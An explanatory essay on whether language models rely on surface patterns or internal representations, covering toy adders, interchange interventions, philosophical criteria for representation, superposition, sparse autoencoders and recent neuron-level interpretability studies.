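# Surface pattern matching and internal representation in language models: can the difference be found in the activations?

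## The question, and what activations are

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. These models hold long conversations, write code and solve logic puzzles, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One explanation is that a model matches patterns in the surface of the text, such as which words tend to follow which. The rival explanation is that it has formed an internal representation of what the text describes, and that this representation shapes its output. Outside the research literature, people raise the same issue when they ask whether a model "really" understands arithmetic or believes its own statements, or only appears to.

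Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made the question testable in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello until it could propose legal next moves. Then they asked whether the network had memorised "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations with no model of what causes the sequence, or relied on an internal representation of the process behind the moves. In Othello that process is easy to describe, because the position of the discs on the board determines which moves are legal. The transcripts list the moves but don't show the board. The process behind ordinary prose is much harder to describe, since it includes grammar, facts about the world and the writer's purposes.

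*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the long-standing sceptical answer before arguing against it. On this view, a language model is akin to an enormous n-gram model, an older kind of program that counts how often each word follows a given run of words, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". The extreme case is the "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table.

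This view appeals partly because the basic training task is predicting text, which can suggest that a model contains only patterns in text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this inference the "String Statistics Strawman" and reject it. They point out that people learn spoken language from sound, and it does not follow that people can represent only acoustic patterns. This argument is sound, but it shows only that a system trained on strings of words could represent something beyond them. Whether a particular model does so is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald accept.

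Good behaviour also doesn't settle whether a model is matching surface patterns or using an internal representation. Some of the linguists to whom Futrell and Mahowald are replying cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it. Two systems can compute the same thing in different ways. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about engineering. They note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

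### Two systems that add

A small example shows how that can happen. Two systems add two-digit numbers. The first looks up the answer in a table with an entry for every pair of numbers from 10 to 99, or 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. The second follows the rule children learn at school. If the first number has digits *a* and *b* and the second has digits *c* and *d*, the system adds *b* + *d* and uses the last digit of the result as the last digit of the answer. It sets a carry, *k*, to 1 if *b* + *d* is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise. The remaining digits of the answer are given by *a* + *c* + *k*.

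For 27 + 45, the last digits add up to 12, so the answer ends in 2 and the carry is 1. The first digit is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the system outputs 72. For 21 + 43, the last digits add up to 4, the carry is 0, and the first digit is 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, which gives 64. The table system instead stores 72 under the first pair and 64 under the second.

Both systems are right on all 8,100 sums, so we can't distinguish them by testing two-digit addition. Three-digit sums would show which system is the table, but only because we know the table's limits in advance. We seldom know the limits of a real language model, because developers train on web-scale collections of text, and Barez and colleagues note that keeping test questions out of these collections has become increasingly difficult.

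The rule system and the table differ internally. The rule system contains a quantity that many sums share, since 3,645 of the 8,100 use the same carry of 1, while the table contains nothing similar. To find such a quantity, a researcher has to go beyond behavioural studies, which examine a model's responses to chosen inputs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) distinguishes these from probing studies, which try to decode information from a model's internal activations, and interventional studies, which alter the internal state and observe what happens to the output.

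### Tokens, layers and activations

Suppose a language model is given the text "27 + 45 =". The software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments. Millière's example is "linguistics", which is three tokens ("ling", "u" and "istics") for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Some models have a single token for a number like 27, and others have a separate token for each digit. The Othello model has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

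The model then converts each token into a list of numbers. At the start, this list reflects only the token and its place in the sequence, so the list for "45" doesn't depend on which tokens came before it. A series of layers then revises the lists. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list at the "=" sign can come to reflect both 27 and 45. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "72" has the highest probability.

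A language model's weights are numbers set during training. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. In this field, an activation means the whole list of numbers at one layer and one position. A model the size of Li and colleagues' Othello network, with eight layers and lists of 512 numbers, would compute a grid of 32 such lists for a text of four tokens.

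The lists change by addition. Each part of each layer takes the current list as its input and adds its own output to it. If *h*₀ is the starting list for a token, and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, the list after layer *L* is, leaving aside a rescaling step,

*h*ₗ = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₗ + *m*ₗ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries the results of earlier layers to later ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. The total is a list of numbers, which is hundreds long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

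Elhage and colleagues conclude from this design that someone could rotate the whole space of possible lists, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So the architecture gives no special meaning to, say, the 300th number in the residual stream. Researchers looking for something like a carry therefore look for a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers, and measure how far an activation lies along it. This measurement is a weighted sum, computed by multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the results.

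Suppose that a system's activations are lists of only two numbers. For 27 + 45 and 58 + 36, which both need a carry, the activations are (3, 2) and (6, 5). For 21 + 43 and 52 + 34, which do not, they are (2, 2) and (5, 5). No cutoff on either number alone separates the two groups, because the second number is 2 or 5 in both, and the first is 3 or 6 with a carry and 2 or 5 without. But along the direction (1, −1), which means subtracting the second number from the first, the sums with a carry score 1 and those without score 0. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that models encode concepts as directions in this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

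### Local and distributed codes

In the toy case, the carry is spread over two numbers, each of which also varies with other things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) introduced the standard terms for this. A local code gives each item its own computing unit, while a distributed code represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many items.

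A network can implement a look-up table with a distributed code as well as a local one, so a distributed code is not in itself evidence of something closer to understanding. Hinton and colleagues warned against treating distributed codes as a rival to schemes such as rule systems, because they saw them as one way of implementing such schemes in a network. They trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 "meanings", each a random selection from 30 features. Knowing one pair was no help with any other, so the task was effectively look-up. Yet each of the 20 units in the middle of the network took part in many strings, and each string involved many units. The trained network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When the experimenters removed a single middle unit, the error rate typically rose slightly for several strings, and no one string was lost.

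Both adders, then, can spread their work over many units. Suppose that they do.

### Three contrasts in one phrase

People often say that a model is either matching patterns or has something "represented inside", but this combines three different contrasts. Comparing the two adders separates them.

Local and distributed coding differ in how information is spread across a network's units. A researcher can test for this by recording single units over many sums, or by disabling them one at a time and noting which sums go wrong. Both adders have distributed codes, so the test cannot show which one holds the table. Local codes would not help either, because an engineer could build the table with 8,100 dedicated units and the rule system with a single unit for the carry.

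Distinguishing stored answers from general variables requires a different experiment. We run the rule system on 21 + 43 and record the part of its activation that holds the carry, which is 0. Then we run it on 27 + 45 and, midway, replace that part with the recorded one. The last digit is still 2, but the first digit is now 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, so the system answers 62 instead of 72. This is the answer we would expect if the replaced part represents the carry. The table system has no carry to replace. If we replace its whole internal state with the one from 21 + 43, it outputs 64, the stored answer to that sum. If we replace only a fragment, the result is a mixture, and we have no particular reason to expect 62.

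Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate such variables in language models, uses the same design. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. This tests whether the system uses the carry, not only whether the information is present. A researcher could probably decode the carry from the table system's activations too, because those activations identify both numbers, which determine the carry, but nothing in that system uses it.

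A third adder could use a heuristic instead of a table or a general rule, carrying only when both last digits are 5 or more. This gives the right carry for 80 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, including those in 27 + 45 and 21 + 43, so the swap just described would produce 62 here as well. The heuristic fails on 28 + 43, where it gives a carry of 0 instead of 1. If we moved the carry from that sum into 21 + 43, the rule system would answer 74, while the heuristic system would still answer 64. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence that a system uses the general rule, and the choice of sums matters as much as their number. Mueller and colleagues score a proposed variable over a whole set of input pairs.

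The last contrast is between training or instructions that change only a system's output and those that also change its internal state. Suppose an engineer wants the rule system to answer 62 to 27 + 45. The engineer could add a final step that replaces 72 with 62, which leaves the carry at 1 and the internal total at 72, or could force the carry itself to 0. Both changes produce the same answer, but a second output that shows whether the internal total exceeds 70 would read "yes" after the first change, in conflict with the stated answer, and "no" after the second. A system's computation can also change while its answers stay the same, as happens for two-digit sums when the rule replaces the table. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility for models that developers update after release, where the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting measured performance. Detecting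 either kind of mismatch requires comparing the system's activations before and after the change, as well as its answers to other questions that depend on the same quantity.

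## Tests for calling an internal state a representation

Nobody assigns meanings to the activations of a trained language model, so researchers need criteria for deciding when an activation represents something. An engineer who designs a system to add numbers doesn't need such criteria for the carried digit, because they already know which part stands for it.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a particular task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, summarises these criteria and compares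 them with a similar account.

Yetman's own account has four conditions. Together they are enough for representation, though Yetman leaves open whether each is necessary. An internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if:

- **Information:** *R* carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information, meaning that its behaviour can depend on *R* in a way that fits what *R* is about.
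- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to *z*, where "robust" means that small changes in conditions don't disrupt it.
- **Role:** *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman's running example is a map of Toronto. Someone can exploit the map's information about the streets if they can navigate by it, but not if they can only mop up spilled milk with it. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But nothing its owner does in relation to ink depends on the map, so the map doesn't represent the ink for that owner.

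### Measuring the information

Yetman defines the information condition with a standard quantity called mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise at learning its value. In bits, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible value. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. If knowing *Y* doesn't reduce the surprise, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Yetman counts any value above zero as information.

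For the adders, let *X* be the correct carry and *Y* the internal state under study. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 need a carry, so *H*(*X*) is 0.993 bits. In the rule system, the state that holds the carry determines *X*, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.993 bits.

The heuristic adder carries only when both last digits are 5 or more, so its internal flag is 1 for 25 of the 100 digit pairs and 0 for the other 75. When the flag is 1, a carry is always correct, so no surprise remains. When the flag is 0, 20 of the 75 pairs still need a carry, which leaves 0.837 bits of surprise. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is therefore 0.75 × 0.837, or about 0.628, and the mutual information is 0.993 − 0.628 = 0.365 bits.

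The table adder scores higher than that. Its internal state determines what the carry should be, so it has the full 0.993 bits of information about the carry, even though the system never uses one. The heuristic flag has barely a third as much information, but it does affect the answer. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the carry has exactly as much information about an activation as the activation has about the carry. Representation goes in only one direction, so any account of it needs conditions beyond mutual information.

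### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". They sort the uses into three levels and decline to pick a single definition.

Under an information-based test, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, provided the dependence isn't spurious. For example, the signals leaving the retina represent which object a person is looking at, because they contain enough information to identify it.

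At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that some reader could use. A common test of format is whether a weighted sum of the activity can recover the information. Object identity fails this test in the retina but passes it in later visual areas of the brain. Unlike the previous level, this one can describe how processing makes information easier to use, even though processing can never add information about the input and usually loses some.

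A state passes the test of use only if it affects what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues give the example of a monkey judging which way a field of dots is drifting. Many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion, but researchers single out one visual area partly because intervening there changes the monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues don't rank these levels. A test that requires current use would miss stored information that becomes useful only later. For example, someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase can't act on its meaning yet, but the stored phrase will matter once they learn the language.

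A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from activations. When the evidence comes from a probe, it is easy to confuse information the network can use with information it does use. Yetman reasons that if a small, simple probe can extract some information, the much larger network can use it too. This is plausible as far as computing power goes, but Baker and colleagues note that a part of the system can't use information that never reaches it.

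### Where the proposals disagree

The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that neural network researchers call practically any causal step between input and output a representation, which he considered "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman quotes this complaint and wrote the four conditions partly to answer it. The level of information is open to a similar objection. Baker and colleagues accept that, on this definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. They defend it as a working tool because it lets computer scientists compare the properties of activations without first arguing about what counts as a representation. That defence is fair for such studies, but the definition can't distinguish internal representation from surface pattern matching, because the table adder satisfies it too.

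A causal requirement doesn't fully answer Ramsey, who objected to counting merely causal states as representations. Baker and colleagues contrast two ways of disturbing a frog's response to prey. A stroke might alter the response, but not because of anything the damaged area represents. Stimulating exactly the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there, which matches the content of the state. An experiment on a language model likewise has to show that the output changes in the way the proposed content predicts, not just that the answer gets worse.

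Harding and Yetman disagree about misrepresentation. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, thinks correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that neither is enough on its own to explain the outcome. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on trips that stay on them. These cases show that success depends on both how accurate a representation is and how a system uses it. They don't show that a state incapable of error could be a representation, because either map could have been wrong. Yetman's other example is knowledge, which represents the world and by definition can't be false. But this may only reflect how people use the word "knowledge", since the underlying belief could have been false.

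A harder problem for Harding's criterion is deciding what counts as an error. On 28 + 43, the heuristic adder's flag is 0 although the sum needs a carry. The flag might be misrepresenting the carry, or it might be correctly representing that the last digits are not both 5 or more. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar case in vision. If a brain area responded the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, it could be misrepresenting the outlets as faces or correctly representing "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet is an error only if the area's task is to detect faces.

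Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace part of the difficulty to the word "information". The philosopher Fred Dretske defined it so that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in that sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information allows for error because it is an average over many cases, so a state can score well overall and still be wrong about one sum. But mutual information doesn't determine what the state is supposed to track. Beckmann and Queloz favour an answer based on training, which keeps internal states that help prediction and so gives them functions they can fail to perform. On this view, if training had shaped the flag to produce correct sums, its 0 on 28 + 43 would be a mistake.

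Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a state represents something only relative to a task. Harding ties each attribution of a representation to a task. Yetman objects that this explains too little, because a map of Toronto helps with trips between any two points in the city, and a model's representation should likewise matter wherever the feature does. But Yetman also requires robust behaviour, and that requirement depends on the task too. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned a shortcut for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It accepts the conclusion if the premise contains all its words. The shortcut does well on common test sets but fails on pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Yetman grants that whether this behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment. The two still disagree about how wide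 a range of tasks and environments an attribution should cover, but a researcher can state the range.

### Does anything rule out look-up?

Yetman argues that look-up cannot explain everything language models do. Yetman grants that a large network can store a huge number of input-output pairs, and that models sometimes recite memorised text. But a pure look-up table returns only what it has stored, so a model that does well on inputs unlike any in its training data isn't relying on one. Yetman concludes that internal representation is the only serious explanation left.

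The evidence comes from two experiments. In one, Li and colleagues retrained their Othello model on transcripts that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. On standard test games, 99.98% of the retrained model's moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original. In the other, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed a language model 60 examples of colour names paired with their numerical computer codes, then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. They also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but preserved the distances and directions between colours. The model scored 36%, although its training text is very unlikely to have contained the rotated pairs.

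Both results are strong evidence against pure look-up. The colour result is weaker evidence that the model had learned the structure well, since the model missed about two thirds of the colours even with three guesses. However, the scoring was strict and would have counted "wine" as wrong where the expected answer was "dark red".

The inference from "not a pure table" to "representation" is less secure, because a table with approximate matching can also answer new inputs. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that files words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored *chaton* as the translation of "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it finds three shared pairs ("ki", "it" and "tt") and correctly outputs *chaton*. Yetman replies that the stored letter pairs are representations of the input, so approximate look-up is one way of using representations, not an alternative to using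 them.

That reply defends the conclusion by weakening it. "Kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the same translator could translate "kitchen" as *chaton*. It generalises to new words, but from a surface cue, which is what sceptics mean by surface pattern matching. Yetman says that the argument takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text. The argument can therefore succeed without settling the popular dispute.

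Yetman also discusses another alternative, heuristics. Suppose Maha picks up her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. Beckmann and Queloz describe such heuristics in the Othello model, including a rule that updates particular squares only when a move is played at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Local rules learned from three quarters of the game tree could also work in the rest. Good play in unfamiliar games therefore can't show that the model tracks the whole board, and Yetman accepts that only experiments on its activations could.

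### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers of it by what a model connects. They reject the choice between a model that understands and one that only matches patterns.

Conceptual understanding links different appearances of the same thing. For example, a direction in one of Anthropic's Claude models responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and also affects what the model writes. State-of-the-world understanding links concepts to form facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks a changing situation, such as an Othello board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised cases with a compact procedure that generates them. For instance, a small network first memorised sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and later learned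 to compute the answers as rotations around a circle.

A single model can combine these tiers with cruder methods, often on the same problem. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and another that it ends in 5. Together they favour 95. The model isn't using the table, the school rule or any single heuristic, so there is no good answer to which of the toy adders it resembles.

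Beckmann and Queloz also cite evidence that these methods are partly separable. Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much small changes to different weights raised a model's average error across many inputs. Some weights mattered broadly, while others mattered only in particular cases. Removing the more specialised weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text verbatim and answer questions from memory, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. The same model contained both memorised material and more general mechanisms.

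A model can have a general mechanism that doesn't always determine its answer. Researchers studying syllogisms found a mechanism that correctly processes logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to content could override it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

Parallel mechanisms also make negative results harder to interpret. If researchers disable the part of Claude that finds the final digit of 36 + 59, the answer might not change, because the part that finds the last two digits supplies the same 5. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a kitchen fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have destroyed it. Unlike someone investigating the fire, researchers can rerun the model on the same input, disabling each part separately and then both together.

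### Patterns at every level of abstraction

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, essentially everything a model does counts as pattern matching, so the useful question is which kinds of patterns it relies on. They test a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, named after a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. In this version, surface regularities, such as which words occur together, can explain everything a language model does.

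The study gave language models descriptions of invented languages whose correct sentences look nothing like ordinary text. The prompts included instructions but no sample answers. The study tested four models from 2024 and 2025, one of them (Qwen) both with and without its reasoning mode, and collected 50 outputs for each rule in each setting.

One set of tasks tested whether models repeat unusual material just because it is in the prompt. Models were asked for an ordinary English story, then for an ordinary story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, and finally for a story in a new language built from those pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0% in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third, so the instruction to use the pairs had a much larger effect than their presence in the prompt. For Llama, the only model without instruction training,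 the share did not differ reliably between the last two conditions.

In other tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb. When also told to make the two verbs unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs, although neighbouring words are usually related. The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints, in which the prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, Qwen in reasoning mode had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and the other two models scored 0.

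These results are hard to explain by counts of which words occur together, and they are evidence against the strong parrot view for at least some models. But Zimmerman and colleagues examined only outputs, and say that their experiments can't show how the models implement the abstractions. Either a general procedure or a collection of fairly abstract heuristics could produce the successes. The steep drop on the hardest task suggests that familiar surface forms still matter a great deal.

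### More precise terms

"Pattern matching" can describe any of these mechanisms, so it helps to replace the everyday phrases with claims that researchers can test separately. Two of the terms below concern statements and training rather than single variables. Belief depth is how far a model's claim generalises, holds up when challenged and produces activations like those for known truths. A change is internalised if it alters the model's internal states and later reasoning as well as its statements.

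| Everyday phrase | More precise term | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| "It only matches the surface" | Surface-cue predictability | Predict the answer from features of the wording alone, and see how much of the performance that explains |
| "The information is in there" | Decodable | Train a probe on the activations and score it on new inputs |
| "It really represents that", in a weaker sense | Usable | Allow only simple probes, and check that the information reaches the parts of the model that would need it |
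| "It really represents that", in a stronger sense | Used | Change the relevant part of the activation and see whether the output changes as its content predicts |
| "It has just memorised the answers" | Look-up | Try inputs that no stored pair covers, and search for an intermediate variable that many cases share |
| "It is using a trick" | Heuristic | Choose inputs for which the suspected heuristic and the general rule give different answers |
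| "It has learned the rule" | Algorithm | Swap the proposed variable across many inputs, including those where likely heuristics fail |
| "It really believes that" | Belief depth | Ask about consequences of the claim, challenge it, and compare its activations with those for known truths |
| "It is just performing" | Not internalised | Compare activations and later reasoning with and without the training or instruction |

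## Whether spread-out coding marks deeper knowledge

The 1986 network that memorised 20 arbitrary word meanings spread them across its units, so distributed coding is not unique to real knowledge, as people often assume when they picture a memorised pattern sitting in one spot. But that network was tiny. For large language models, researchers first have to find out how spread out the codes are, and in late 2026 several studies challenged what much of the field had believed about this.

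"Distributed" can also mean two things, which a note from Anthropic calls composition and superposition. In composition, a network represents an item by combining features, so a red circle might activate one unit for "red" and another for "circle". In superposition, features share the same units.

### Three features in two numbers

A feature is a property of the input that a model might track, such as whether a text is in French. Under the superposition hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, a layer with *d* activation values encodes far more than *d* features.

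The smallest case has three features stored in two numbers. Suppose a layer encodes whether a text is about sport, whether it is in French and whether it contains a date. It gives "sport" the direction (1, 0), "French" the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and "date" the direction (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The activation for a text is the sum of the directions for the features it has. A later layer reads each feature by taking a weighted sum of the activation's two numbers, with that feature's direction as the weights.

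| Features of the text | Activation | Sport reading | French reading | Date reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sport and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the right features in the first two cases, although at half strength in the second. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that without such a nonlinear step, a network can keep only as many features as it has dimensions and discards the rest. A nonlinear network can let directions overlap and filter out the interference. In the third case the directions cancel, and no later layer can distinguish the text from one with none of the features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that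 rare features suit superposition best because they seldom interfere with one another.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when few features are active on any input, the number a layer can store and make available to linear readers can grow exponentially with its number of units. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in theoretical models, a single linear map can recover every combination of features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. A more elaborate decoder, which searches for a sparse explanation of the activation, can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

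This geometry doesn't depend on what the features are. The readings in the table would be the same if "French" were a spelling habit, a memorised name or the carry in a sum. Researchers have built toy models in which the network superposes memorised examples, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) mentions in its history of the idea.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

In the example, neither number identifies a feature on its own. The first is 1 for sport and −0.5 for either of the others. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain such neurons, but so would a simpler arrangement in which two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These features don't interfere, yet each number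 depends on both.

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, interest in superposition grew after a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use it in some situations. If large models did the same, someone reading one neuron at a time would see fragments of many features. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, from which they can rebuild the original. In the example above, a sparse autoencoder would ideally turn the two numbers back into three, one for each feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from 2023, reported that the learned features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

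In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several problems with learned features: the rebuilt activation never quite matches the original, one concept can split into several features, and training the second network takes extra computation. They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons.

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. It multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, but rotating the neurons' activations generally does change it, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues found that earlier work had measured the MLP's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' contributions. When they measured the neurons themselves, they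 needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the same behaviour.

The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each neuron affected this preference, then left the most influential neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their average values. With about 200 neurons left unchanged, the preference was almost intact. When they instead fixed only those 200, it almost disappeared. This set of neurons was about as small as the best set of learned features.

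They also studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state a given city is in. Small sets of neurons carried the step from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

### The return to neurons in late 2026

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description based only on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

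Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally carried concepts related to that fact.

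They interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed this lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words. It averages, over many positions in many texts, how small changes at one layer affect later results. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. A lens built around words could also miss a contribution that has no verbal equivalent, such as one that tracks position in a sentence. The 1% figure is therefore best read as applying only to contributions that can be put into words.

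In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads those neurons in combination.

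Cammarata also retrained the classifier with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. We would expect the smaller versions to combine unrelated things instead if a lack of room forced networks into superposition.

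Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately because they can have different roles. About 90% of these sides had one main role, 7% had two related roles, and the remaining 2–4% were unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools have changed since then. The new percentages also depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one role. Cammarata presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

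The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's average prediction error (its loss) by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

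They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the alternatives were random text, so even a vague description could pass. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The judge model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

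### What the replies leave standing

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, one expert processes every token, and the original test had left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. These results limit the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether each neuron has an intelligible role.

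Another reply concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. The last case matters most here, because a neuron's role on familiar text may not show how the model handles a new rule.

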